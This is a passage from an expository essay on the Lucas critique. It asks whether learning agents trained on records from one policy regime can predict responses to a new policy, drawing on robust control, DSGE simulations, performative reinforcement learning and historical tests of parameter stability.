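So a margin for sampling error does absorb small responses. But nothing in the agent's calculation would make it stop at 0.48.

Allowing for uncertain estimates is worthwhile in economics for other reasons. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study a central bank choosing an interest rate path with an estimated model. One method treats the estimates as true, and another minimises the average loss over all plausible parameter values. In their simulations, the averaging method had the lower expected loss for at least 95 per cent of the parameter values they tried. When the bank acted without announcing its plans, the median regret (the extra loss compared with a bank that knew the true parameters) was almost 8 times as large under the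 first method as under the averaging method.

Kitagawa and Martinalli also develop a rule that is closer to a pessimistic agent. When several structural models fit the data equally well, it picks the path whose worst result across those models is best. Both this rule and the averaging method address uncertainty about how the economy reacts to interest rates. When the bank's moves are surprises, the models assume that the public still expects the old rule. A worst case over such models therefore leaves out the possibility that people learn the new rule.

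### Modest interventions

Pessimism also keeps an agent near its data, so the environment should have less to respond to. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed a similar idea for central banks in *Modest policy interventions*, asking which actions are small enough for the public to regard them as part of the existing regime.

In Leeper and Zha's model, the money supply grows by about 3 per cent a year in one regime and 13 per cent in the other, and the regime occasionally switches at random. People observe money growth but not the regime, so they use Bayes' rule to work out which regime they are probably in. The direct effect of an intervention is the effect it would have if nobody revised these beliefs, and the rest of its effect comes from the revision. Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by its standard deviation and call the intervention modest if the result is well below 2.

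They compared several ways of expanding the money supply over four years. The first column gives the size of each monthly shock, again in standard deviations, and the others give the effects on output in the last month.

| Intervention | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 in each of 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 in each of 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.33 in each of 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
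| 0.67 in each of 48 months, more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The small, steady expansion changes beliefs much more in the long run than the large, brief one. By the end, people think there is only a 4 per cent chance that the low-growth regime still applies, and their response cancels the whole gain in output. The four huge shocks also convince people that the regime has changed, but only briefly, because money growth soon returns to normal.

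A learner that counted individual actions would rank these two interventions in the wrong order. In normal times, about a quarter of all months have a shock of at least 0.67, so the data cover that action very well. A shock of 8 would practically never occur, so a pessimistic agent would avoid it. But the steady expansion is a very rare sequence, even though each action in it is common. The average of 48 independent shocks has a standard deviation of only 1/√48, or 0.144, so an average of 0.67 is more than 4.6 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance about twice in a million tries.

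A pessimistic agent might still notice the problem if its state recorded cumulative effects, such as how far prices had risen above their trend. The steady expansion would then take it to states that are rare in the data, and its penalty would grow. The inspector's records contain no cumulative effects, since each case is recorded as if no others had come before it.

But the inspector could borrow the idea of modesty. Under the old policy, the share of inspections in a run of 100 cases has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a cut from 0.50 to 0.45 is only one standard deviation and unremarkable. The same cut is two standard deviations over 400 cases and ten over 10,000. The inspector can calculate this from the old policy, without knowing how owners would respond. A large deviation warns that owners may respond, but does not show by how much.

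Such a warning can be a false alarm. In the last row of the table, the direct effect is large, but the two regimes are so similar that people have little reason to revise their beliefs. Leeper and Zha therefore treat a large value as necessary but not sufficient for the Lucas critique to matter. They also note that the test can miss a problem if people already doubt that the old regime is still in force.

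Keeping an action constant can be a large change of policy. Leeper and Zha calculated the effect of holding the Federal Reserve's main interest rate at its September 1990 level of 8.20 per cent for four years. Central banks often assume a constant rate when they make forecasts, but the Fed would normally have changed the rate as the economy changed, so keeping it constant would have required larger and larger departures from its usual behaviour. The direct effect on output was −7.1 standard deviations. Raising the rate to 8.95 per cent by November and keeping it there until January was a modest change, with no direct effect above 1.5 standard deviations. In the model, it still raised the probability that the economy would shrink in 1991 to 53 per cent, from 27 per cent with the cuts that the Fed actually made.

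These results support Sims's view that fitted relations are useful for ordinary decisions within a regime, but they do not show that a policymaker who optimises will keep to such decisions. Kitagawa and Martinalli accept that unannounced changes of interest rates are safe to analyse this way only if they are modest and brief. They then work out the best path of interest rates for the Fed over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. Under both of their main methods, rates should have been much higher than the Fed actually set. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates by averaging over the parameters gives a smoother and more moderate path, but it still requires large surprises for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli concede that this makes it less credible that the public would be surprised every time.

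### Theories of the response

Rational expectations let Lucas calculate θ(λ) for rules that no government had ever tried. Xu argues that a learner trained on data from one regime cannot recover how forward-looking variables would respond to a new rule, so the analyst has to solve a structural model again under that rule.

This seems too strong, at least for some economies. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, show that for a broad family of structural models in linear form, an analyst can work out how the economy would develop under another rule from forecasts that use a large amount of information and the effects of policy shocks over time. The analyst does not need to identify any other shocks. The method works because people in these models care about the rule only through the path of policy they expect, so the right combination of news about future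 interest rates can put them in the same position as a new rule would.

The method requires a lot of data. Kitagawa and Martinalli use a related method to choose an announced path over eight quarters, but they have only three usable kinds of policy shock. They measured the effects of one so imprecisely that they had to discard the parameter values under which that shock hardly moved interest rates. For an agent, the equivalent would be records of cases in which people heard about its actions before it took them, and the inspector has no such records.

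Outside economics, a learner may have no theory of how others will respond when its policy changes. Road users, opponents in a game and other learning programs do not all pursue known goals. Moll doubts that rational expectations are realistic even for households, so the difference between economics and these settings is one of degree.

A weak theory may be enough to prevent harm. Suppose the inspector's agent assumes only that more inspections never lead to more violations. It knows that the violation rate is 5 per cent at p = 0.5. For any higher share, the rate is at most 5 per cent, so the cost is at most p + 0.5(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. For any lower share, the rate could be as high as 100 per cent. The agent therefore keeps the old policy, with a cost of 0.75. It misses the small improvement at 0.59, but it avoids the cost of 6. This result depends on the assumption, which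 could be false if, for example, some owners resent frequent inspections and stop cooperating.

### Announcements, past actions and code

How much a learner can discover from its records depends on what people respond to. If they respond only to what the agent has done so far, the environment depends on the history rather than on the policy. Grand-Clément defines a Markov decision process so that a policy may depend on the whole history, but the kernel may depend only on the current state and action. If the learner includes the relevant history in the state, the kernel can depend on that history too.

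Suppose each restaurant owner keeps a running estimate q of the share of cases that the inspector checks. After each case, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards 1 if there was an inspection, and towards 0 if there was not. The violation rate is 0.6 × 12^(−2q). This environment is the same for every policy. If the inspector keeps checking a share p of cases, q settles around p.

Even under the old policy, q varies a little by chance. An agent that included q in its model could divide its 5,000 skipped cases into those where q was below one half and those where it was above:

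| Fraction α | Violations, q below one half | Violations, q above one half | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 8.4% | 3.3% | 7.7 |
| 1/100 | 5.8% | 4.4% | 2.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 0.7 |

If owners have short memories, the agent can see their response clearly in the old records, but if they judge the inspector by roughly the last thousand cases, it cannot distinguish a response from chance. Its models include both the true environment and one in which violations never respond. Even with α = 1/10, q falls below 0.15 only about once in a thousand cases, so the agent has to guess what happens near zero.

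A richer state can still make a pessimistic agent safer, because a policy that changes the consequences of an action then also leads to states that the data barely cover. Suppose the agent treats the last ten cases as part of the state. If it never inspected, it would almost always be in the state "ten skips in a row". Under the old policy, that state followed by another skip makes up one case in 2,048, so the coverage ratio rises from 2 to 2,048. The agent has about five such cases in its 10,000 records. By Hoeffding's inequality, it cannot rule out a violation rate of 61 per cent, so it will not stop inspecting. But every other sequence of ten is equally rare, so an agent that treated each sequence separately would inspect every case, at a cost of 1.

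People may also respond to an announcement before the agent has acted on it. Kitagawa and Martinalli treat this as a different decision problem, in which the announcement is the action. If the city publishes a notice that inspections will end, violations can rise the same day, while the last ten cases still look normal. The agent could add the announcement to the state too, but the old records contain at most one value of it.

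Announcements also raise a problem that economists call time inconsistency. Once people have adjusted to a promise, whoever made it may do better by breaking it. An inspector who promised to check the optimal 59 per cent of cases would face this temptation, and the promise works only if owners believe the inspector will keep it.

A response to the agent's code goes further, because anyone who reads the program can see what the agent would do in situations that have never occurred. If the program skips every restaurant on the night of a cup final, owners who have read it can exploit this at the first cup final, before they could have learned it from the agent's past actions.

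Readers of the code may also be able to predict the agent's random choices, which nature cannot do in the usual robust model. Suppose the inspector still checks half of all cases, but owners know which half. Owners in the other half know they will not be checked, and their violation rate is 60 per cent. The average cost rises from 0.75 to 3.50, even though the inspector follows the same policy and takes the same actions equally often. An uncertainty set fitted to the old log would not allow for this change in owners' behaviour.

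### Responses that help

A response to a policy can also make it work better than the fitted model predicts, as in Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit. A pessimistic agent's guarantee still holds, but the agent may miss an improvement. Assuming that violations stay at 5 per cent, the inspector's agent would estimate the cost of inspecting 59 per cent of cases at about 0.80 and reject the policy, although the real cost is 0.72.

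Helpful and harmful responses might roughly cancel out if somebody picked the new policy at random, but an optimising agent looks for opportunities that the old policy left unused. Some of these, like the savings at Fort Knox, exist only because the old policy left them unused. Harmful responses are therefore more likely where the agent gains at other people's expense, or where the old policy was restraining those people. Where interests coincide, a consistent new rule may work better than one would expect from the records, as with drivers who benefit from predictable traffic lights.

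### Robust control in economics

Economists have used worst-case planning themselves, and one of the leading figures was Lucas's collaborator Sargent. From the late 1990s, he and Lars Peter Hansen adapted robust control, a method that engineers use to keep machines stable when their models are slightly wrong. The decision maker starts with an approximating model P̂, which it considers useful but probably not exact, and solves

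max_π min_Q V^π(Q), over all Q with D(Q‖P̂) ≤ η

D is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The allowed models form an entropy ball around P̂, and η sets its size. In a closely related version, nature may choose any model, but the objective includes a penalty for moving away from P̂.

The difficulty is again choosing the size of the set. Hansen and Sargent choose it using detection error probabilities. They reason that a sensible decision maker should worry only about models that the data could not easily distinguish from P̂. The analyst simulates samples of length T from P̂ and from the worst-case model, then uses a likelihood ratio test to guess which model produced each sample. The detection error probability is the share of wrong guesses when both models are equally likely. It is 50 per cent if the models are identical, and it falls as the set grows. Economists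 often choose a set that gives a probability of 10 or 20 per cent.

Suppose a quarterly shock is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the worst-case model shifts its mean by w. The relative entropy is w²/2 per quarter, and the detection error probability is

Φ(−w√T/2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 150 quarters and a probability of 10 per cent, w is about 0.21. For 600 quarters it is about 0.10. The decision maker fears smaller errors when it has more data, just as a pessimistic agent does.

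This calibration depends on the existing regime in two ways. Analysts usually estimate the approximating model from past data and set T to the length of the past sample. They run the simulations with the new policy in force, but a simulation can include a response to that policy only if the approximating model does. The detection test limits the errors that could have escaped notice so far, and even a large change caused by the new policy could not have been noticed before it happened.

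In the inspection example, with 5,000 skipped cases and a detection error probability of 10 per cent, the agent allows for a violation rate of up to 5.8 per cent. If violations do not respond to inspection in the approximating model, skipping a case costs at most 0.58, and the agent stops inspecting. If the agent instead applies the same margin, a factor of 1.16, to the imperfect curve 0.4 × 8^(−2p) from the earlier table, it inspects about 60 per cent of cases, at a real cost of 0.72. The true violation rate is within the margin whenever the agent inspects more than about 32 per cent of cases, but not at p = 0, where the agent allows for 46 per cent and the true rate is 60 per cent.

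Hansen and Sargent's decision makers are often better placed than an agent that puts a margin around a kernel fitted to old records. Their approximating models commonly include people who look ahead, so the models already contain the main response to policy, and the entropy ball covers errors in how that response is described. The agent's kernel has no theory of the response.

Some economists doubt worst-case rules even when the model is structural. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls them appealing shortcuts, but not improvements on decisions that follow Leonard Savage's axioms. Someone who follows those axioms gives every possible model a probability and maximises the expected result. A worst-case rule often amounts to doing this with an unfavourable set of probabilities, which the analyst can examine. In the inspector's case, those probabilities would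 put all the weight on a constant violation rate of 5.8 per cent and none on deterrence. Few people familiar with restaurants would accept that, so examining the probabilities would expose the mistake before the agent acted.

A later defence, *Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, separates uncertainty about which model on a list is correct from the fear that every model on the list is wrong. It treats this fear as uncertainty about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data. A learner that has listed only kernels with fixed violation rates needs the second kind of doubt, but recognising this does not tell it how large the error could be.

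## Simulations of a change of policy

In a simulation, the experimenter can change the policy and compare a learner's predictions with what happens next. Governments and companies cannot measure the error as reliably, because they never see what would have happened under the policy they abandoned. The drawback is that the experimenter also decides how the environment responds.

### Forecasting models with rational expectations

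Soon after Lucas's article, Paul Anderson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis examined how much the treatment of expectations mattered in models that economists used. People in these models usually formed expectations by mechanically extrapolating from the past. In *Rational Expectations Forecasts From Nonrational Models* (1978), Anderson took versions of two of these models, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the larger Federal Reserve-MIT-Penn model, and simulated them as if people had rational expectations. He then compared policies under which the money supply grew at different constant rates.

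In the earlier Phillips curve example, the whole predicted gain in output after inflation rises to 5 per cent depends on how suppliers form expectations. Suppliers who correct half of their error each year produce 4.8 extra units in total, whereas suppliers who expect the rise produce no extra units.

Anderson's results were similar. Anderson (1978) explained in *Rational Expectations* that, in the standard versions, people took years to catch on to a more inflationary policy. The policy could lower unemployment significantly only if they stayed fooled for that long. In *"Rational" Forecasts from "Nonrational" Models*, Anderson reported that the St. Louis model with rational expectations behaved like the small theoretical models of Lucas, Sargent and Neil Wallace, in which certain changes of policy rule have no effect on unemployment. He concluded that the problem Lucas had identified might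 be very large in practice.

But this experiment compares two assumptions about people, and Anderson acknowledged that it did not show which was right. Real people may fall between the two. In the example, the total gain would be about 2.7 units if suppliers corrected 90 per cent of their error each year, and 24 if they corrected only 10 per cent.

### Neural networks under a new policy rule

Xu built a set of simulated economies called DSGE-Gym to test learners in the same way. They are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which random shocks hit an economy whose households and firms plan ahead with rational expectations. After changing the policy rule, Xu solves the model again, so everyone in the economy knows the new rule and acts on it.

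Xu simulates eight economies with between 11 and 230 variables. For each one, he generates 5,000 quarters of data under the usual policy rule. This is 1,250 years, far more data than any real economy can provide. He then trains several learners on the data, ranging from a linear regression to a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. Each learner predicts all the variables in the next quarter from their current values and the shocks about to occur, so unforeseen shocks cannot explain a wrong prediction. The learners do not receive the policy rule.

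Xu then tests the learners on 1,000 quarters under a different rule. He measures each variable in standard deviations of the original training data and takes the root mean square of the prediction errors. An error of 1 is therefore roughly as large as the economy's normal fluctuations. On new data from the old rule, the learners' errors are between about 0.004 and 0.08.

The table gives the transformer's errors under the new rule. The last column is for a transformer trained on the same amount of data, but with larger shocks and several policy rules.

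| Economy | Change of rule | Trained on the old rule | Trained on varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest economy | Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Labour market | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate | New carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| New firms | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| New Keynesian | Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation and output | 0.19 | 0.14 |
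| Two kinds of household | Taxes react more strongly to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries | Central banks also react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Euro area and United States | Euro area's central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Xu attributes the contrast to the states each new rule leads to. In the first four economies, the training data do not contain these states. Cheaper entry, for instance, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. In the New Keynesian economy, where firms find it costly to change their prices, a central bank that responds more strongly to inflation makes the economy fluctuate less around the same average, so the learner sees mostly familiar states. Xu gives the same explanation for the economies with two kinds of household and with two countries.

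### Separating new states from changed behaviour

In Xu's simplest economy, government spending normally varies around an average of 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 per cent. The new rule raises the average to 0.25, an increase of almost ten of the old standard deviations. A learner trained under the old rule has no data near this level, so much of its error probably comes from that lack of data.

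Some of the error would remain even if the learner extrapolated perfectly. Under the old rule, above-average spending moved 10 per cent of the way back to the average each quarter. A learner that knew this rule exactly would predict that spending at 0.25 would fall by about 2.2 per cent in the next quarter, or roughly one standard deviation. Under the new rule, 0.25 is the average, so spending at that level has no tendency to fall.

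The New Keynesian economy comes closer to isolating the effect of changed consequences, because its states are mostly familiar. All five learners have almost the same error there, between 0.19 and 0.21, whereas their errors in the simplest economy range from 0.69 to 2.91. This suggests that they all learned the old New Keynesian economy well and are wrong mainly because it changed. If poor extrapolation were the cause, we would expect a linear regression and a transformer to have different errors.

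Another of Xu's tests isolates missing coverage by keeping the old rule and making all shocks five times as large. The transformer's error in the New Keynesian economy rises to 4.33, about 22 times its error under the new policy rule. The comparison is extreme, since shocks of that size would almost never occur. Still, changed consequences account for only a small part of the largest errors in DSGE-Gym.

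Even the 0.19 includes error in predicting the interest rate as well as how people respond, because the learner is not given the central bank's new rule. When inflation is 1 per cent above target, the old rule raises the rate by about 0.3 per cent in the same quarter and the new one by about 0.6. An agent that chose the new rule itself would have this information. Xu reports a single error for all the variables, so we cannot tell how much of it comes from households and firms.

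Predictions one quarter ahead can make an error look too small. Suppose a learner knows the old spending rule exactly and starts from the new average of 0.25. Its forecast is 2.2 per cent too low after one quarter and 18 per cent too low after five years. DSGE-Gym includes tasks that require longer forecasts and planning, but Xu has so far reported results only for forecasts one quarter ahead.

### Training on several policy rules

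Xu tests the learner on a rule that is already in the varied training data. Of the 5,000 quarters, 2,000 come from four alternative rules, and the tested rule is one of them. The improvement from 2.91 to 0.30 is therefore weak evidence that training on simulated data from many policies prepares a learner for a new policy. Similarly, if the inspector's records had included a long period without inspections, the agent would have known that violations rise to 60 per cent.

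Xu claims that a structural model can produce data that no single history contains. He acknowledges that the result does not show that a learner can cope with an unfamiliar rule. He proposes two stricter tests, one that leaves the tested rule out of the training data and one that compares the structural model with a simpler way of generating varied data. The second test is needed to tell how much of the benefit comes from economic theory and how much from variety alone.

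The remedy also requires a simulator that contains the right response to the policy. DSGE-Gym meets this condition because its training and test data come from the same model. Even a simplified version of that model is much less reliable. Xu replaced the simplest economy's equations with linear approximations, which are accurate only for small movements. When shocks were five times as large, this version had an error of about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a small neural network with no economic theory.

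DSGE-Gym does not test a pessimistic agent, but its results suggest where pessimism would help. In the simplest economy, an agent that penalised unfamiliar states would have good reason to avoid the new rule, since average spending would be almost ten standard deviations outside its normal range. In the New Keynesian economy, the states would resemble those under the old rule, so the penalty would be small. If the agent based its margin on the fitted model's errors on new data from the old rule, which were at most about 0.08, the error of 0.19 under the new rule would be more than twice the margin. Pessimism would therefore probably prevent the largest errors in Xu's tests, but not those that arise because the same actions in familiar states have different effects under the new rule.

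### Parameters that only look structural

Xu keeps tastes and technology fixed when the policy rule changes, so DSGE-Gym cannot test whether parameters that economists call structural stay constant. An experimenter can test this by simulating an economy with many different households, fitting a model with one typical household to the results, and repeating both steps under another policy. If the estimates of the typical household's tastes differ between the policies, those tastes are not structural parameters.

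A small invented economy shows how this can happen. Each household works full time if its take-home pay exceeds a fixed personal minimum, and otherwise does not work. These minimums are spread evenly between 40 and 90. Pay before tax is 100. With a tax of 20 per cent, take-home pay is 80, and 80 per cent of households work. If pay rises by 1 per cent, take-home pay rises to 80.8 and the share of households working rises to 81.6 per cent, which is 2 per cent more workers than before. An analyst who treats the economy as one typical household concludes that its labour supply has an elasticity of 2, meaning that it rises by 2 per cent when pay rises by 1 per cent.

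The government then raises the tax to 40 per cent, so take-home pay falls to 60. With a constant elasticity of 2, the analyst predicts that employment will fall to 0.8 × (60/80)², or 45 per cent, but it falls to 40 per cent. If the analyst estimates the elasticity again using small changes in pay under the new tax, the result is 3. No household's preferences have changed, but a different group of households is now close to the point where working becomes worthwhile.

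A model that included the spread of households' minimums would predict both results correctly, but the employment figures under the old tax contain little information about households whose minimum is far below 80.

### Retraining in a grid world

Simulations of performative reinforcement learning use much simpler environments and mostly examine whether repeated retraining stabilizes. Mandal and colleagues used a grid on which a character walks from a start to a goal. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 on ordinary cells, 0.02 on slightly worse ones and 0.5 on dangerous ones. The learner chooses the direction of each step, but a majority of the other agents, called followers, can overrule it. A follower receives a penalty of 0.05 whenever it intervenes. The followers plan with slightly different maps, so they may disagree with the learner about the best route.

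Whenever the learner changes its policy, the followers recalculate the value of each of their options. They then choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β controls how sharply they respond. With only two options, "overrule" and "accept", the probability of overruling would be:

| Value of overruling compared with accepting | β = 10 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 lower | 38% | 0.005% |
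| 0.05 higher | 62% | 99.995% |

With β = 200, a small change in the learner's policy can turn followers who almost never interfere into followers who almost always do. Retraining did not settle in this case. With β = 10, it settled only if the penalty λ for extreme policies was large enough.

In these first experiments, the learner was told exactly how the followers had responded. Mandal and colleagues then gave it only a limited number of recorded walks after each deployment. More records brought the learner closer to the stable policy. With 500 or 1,000 walks per round, the better of two methods also limited how much more often the new policy could visit any state and action than the recorded walks had. Like a pessimistic agent's caution, this limit keeps the policy near the data. But the two methods differed in other ways too, so the limit may not explain the better result.

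The experiments mainly measure the distance between one policy and the next, so a learner that settled on a poor policy would count as a success. So would an inspector who settled on the stable rate of 36 per cent, even though it costs more than the old policy. The experiments do not show the loss that matters for the Lucas critique, which is how far a learner's reward after deployment falls short of the reward predicted from its old records.

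Later work made the environment's response more realistic. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model an environment that depends on its own previous state as well as on the current policy, so it adjusts over several rounds. Their preferred method keeps a policy in place for several rounds and then retrains on the records from all those rounds. In their simulations, it settled much faster than earlier methods and reached better solutions.

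Gradual adjustment also makes a short trial misleading. Suppose the inspector stops inspecting and the violation rate rises from 5 per cent towards 60 per cent, closing a twentieth of the remaining gap each week. Over the first two weeks the average cost per case is about 0.64, lower than the 0.75 under the old policy. In week 27 it is about 4.55. An agent retrained on the first two weeks of records would conclude that the new policy was a success.

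Chen and Huang report that their algorithm, which deploys different policies and compares the results, found better policies in simulation than repeated retraining did.

### Simulated people based on real data

Researchers can make simulated people more realistic by having them imitate the recorded decisions of real people. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated households to imitate those in survey data and placed them in an economy with a conventional structure. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent. Forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual levels.

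The model also served as a planning tool. A language model that used it to compare possible tax policies achieved 8.9 per cent higher GDP in simulation than one that chose taxes directly, and 10.3 per cent higher when the simulation included an epidemic.

These gains depend on how the copied households react to taxes. An imitation of past decisions is itself a fitted relation, so it may fail under a new tax rule. Mi and colleagues also found that changes in individual behaviour, especially in hours worked, were harder to predict than levels, yet a tax is likely to affect such changes. To test policy changes, they compared the model's short-run response to government borrowing with that of an established economic model. The responses were similar in some respects, such as higher consumption and lower investment, but the established model's response is also a theoretical prediction.

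A simulation can show that a mechanism works and how large its effect would be if people behaved as the programmer assumed. Simulations built on the inspector's three possible response curves would predict different amounts of harm from ending inspections, and each prediction would be correct if restaurant owners responded as its curve assumes. To find out which curve describes real owners, somebody has to change the inspection rate and count the violations.

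## Historical data: how far economic relations moved when policy changed

Economists have used records of past policy changes to measure how far fitted relations moved afterwards. An early attempt, Lucas's *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), compared 18 countries in the 1950s and 1960s. In his theory, as in the earlier example, suppliers respond less to a surprising price if the general price level is erratic. Faster growth in total spending should therefore raise output where spending is usually stable, but mostly raise prices where it is volatile. Lucas estimated that about nine tenths of such an increase went into output within the year in the United States, and almost none in Argentina.

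The contrast is large, but it depends on only two countries with highly volatile demand, Argentina and Paraguay. They also differed from the others in many ways besides their governments' behaviour. A more direct test would follow one country through a change of policy.

### The 1970s

The United States seemed to provide that test in the 1970s. Inflation peaked at 12 per cent in December 1974 and at more than 14 per cent in March 1980, and unemployment reached 9 per cent in 1975. On the old Phillips curve, high inflation went with low unemployment. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) points out that economists could read Lucas's article both as a rule for building models and as an explanation of this combination of high inflation and high unemployment, known as stagflation. On the second reading, policy had changed, people had revised their expectations,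 and the curve had moved as a result.

Many of the economists whom Lucas criticised accepted his logic but not his explanation. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes how two generations of Keynesians replied. Franco Modigliani, of the older generation, agreed that policy can change the structure of the economy and said he objected only to how Lucas's followers applied the idea. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. The older Keynesians mostly left it to Lucas's side to show that the effect mattered in practice.

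Younger Keynesians, including Alan Blinder, Robert Gordon and Olivier Blanchard, tested whether the parameters of their models had shifted and concluded that the instability Lucas had assumed was not there. The models had performed badly during the stagflation, but Keynesians thought they could fix them more simply by adding supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil.

A single bad year cannot settle this dispute. In the earlier example, the fitted relation put output 2.4 units above trend when inflation was 5 per cent. Suppose output is only at trend in such a year. Lucas would say that suppliers had come to expect inflation of 5 per cent, and a Keynesian could say that expensive oil had reduced output by 2.4 units. Once oil is cheap again, the old relation should return if the Keynesian is right, but not if suppliers still expect high inflation.

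### Testing for two breaks

Econometricians later developed a formal test that looks for a change in policy and a change in behaviour separately. It tests for super exogeneity. An interest rate is super exogenous for an equation describing people's behaviour if the equation's parameters stay the same when the central bank changes how it sets the rate. Take an equation for money demand, which predicts how much money people hold from their income, prices and the interest rate. The test has three steps:

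1. Estimate an equation for the central bank's policy and look for a date at which its coefficients changed. If there is no such date, the record contains no change of policy to learn from.
2. Estimate the money demand equation separately for the years before and after that date, and test whether its coefficients differ.
3. Compare the results. If policy changed and money demand did not, the data reject the Lucas critique for this equation and this change of policy. If both changed at about the same time, the data are consistent with the critique, although something else may have shifted money demand.

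The Chow test is a common way to carry out the comparison in step 2. Let S be the sum of squared errors when one equation covers the whole sample, and S₁ and S₂ the sums when each period has its own equation. With T observations and k coefficients, the test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(T − 2k)]

Two equations always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the data cover 120 quarters, each equation has four coefficients, and the squared errors from the two separate equations sum to 100. If the single equation's squared errors sum to 110, F is 2.8, above the usual limit of about 2.45, and the analyst concludes that the coefficients changed. If they sum to 105, F is 1.4, and the analyst does not reject the hypothesis that the coefficients stayed the same.

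Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and classified the evidence in each. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. In their own example, money demand in the United Kingdom, super-exogeneity tests gave evidence against it, and they reported that numerous other studies had found the same for other relations. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a later meta-analysis, covered the studies that did seem to support Lucas and concluded that the support vanishes once one discounts models with a questionable specification. That conclusion depends on which specifications one considers questionable, and a model that handles expectations badly is the kind Lucas expected to fail.

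### The Federal Reserve after 1979

In October 1979, the Federal Reserve under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures to fight inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, used quarterly data from 1966 to 1997 to ask which models remained stable through this change. They also considered 1982, when the Fed returned to procedures similar to the old ones, and 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman.

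Estrella and Fuhrer started with an equation in which the Fed's interest rate responds to inflation and to the output gap, the percentage difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. When they fitted the equation to data up to the third quarter of 1979, its typical error was 0.77 percentage points within that period and 1.85 afterwards. Two formal tests gave weaker evidence of a break in 1979, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.26. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and economists usually look for one below 0.05. Neither test found a break in 1982 or 1987. Estrella and Fuhrer nevertheless allowed for breaks at all three dates because they knew the Fed had made real changes.

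They then compared two kinds of model for inflation and output. In the backward-looking model, both variables depend only on past values, as in the models Lucas criticised. In the forward-looking one, they depend on what people with rational expectations think will happen next. The p-values for the hypothesis that the inflation and output equations did not change after the third quarter of 1979 were:

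| Model | Later period ends in 1982 | Ends in 1987 | Ends in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 |

The model designed to remain accurate after a change of policy broke down, while the one that should have failed by Lucas's argument remained stable. Estrella and Fuhrer do not conclude that economists should stop building forward-looking models. A model can include expectations and still misrepresent what people want or how they form those expectations. The forward-looking models tested here also fitted poorly from the start. Taken singly, their simple equations predicted inflation and output no better than the average of each variable did. The result is therefore stronger evidence against two theories of behaviour than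 against the idea that behaviour depends on policy.

The backward-looking model was not entirely stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they rejected stability for its inflation and output equations, with a p-value of 0.019 and a break in 1983. They concluded that none of the models could be called stable over the whole period.

### Could the tests have detected a break?

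A test that finds no break is informative only if it would probably have detected a break had there been one. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was true and quantitatively important. In samples of realistic size, the super-exogeneity test could not detect it. If this holds for real economies, the many negative results that Ericsson and Irons collected are weak evidence about how people behaved.

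In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (working paper 2002, journal article 2005), Rudebusch objected that Lindé's simulated economy did not move much like a real one, and that its policy rules, based on the money supply, were hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. His own simulation used an estimated model of the United States and three published estimates of how the Fed's behaviour had changed. In one, by John Taylor, the Fed raised its rate by 0.81 percentage points for each one-point rise in inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

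Rudebusch simulated 120 quarters of data under an early policy rule and 120 under a later one, assuming that everybody in the economy understood the new rule at once. He then fitted backward-looking equations and applied the Chow test at the known date of the change. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and for three economies in which expectations mattered to different degrees. The median detection rate was only 6 per cent and the highest 15.8 per cent, although the test finds a break about 5 per cent of the time even when nothing has changed.

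Rudebusch did not think a weak test was the main reason. The coefficients themselves moved little, and when he fed the same shocks into equations fitted under different rules, the predicted paths of inflation and output were similar. A fitted relation breaks only if the rule changes a lot and behaviour is highly sensitive to the rule. In his model, that sensitivity depended mostly on how strongly interest rates affect spending. When he roughly doubled that effect, to a value he considered fairly extreme, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

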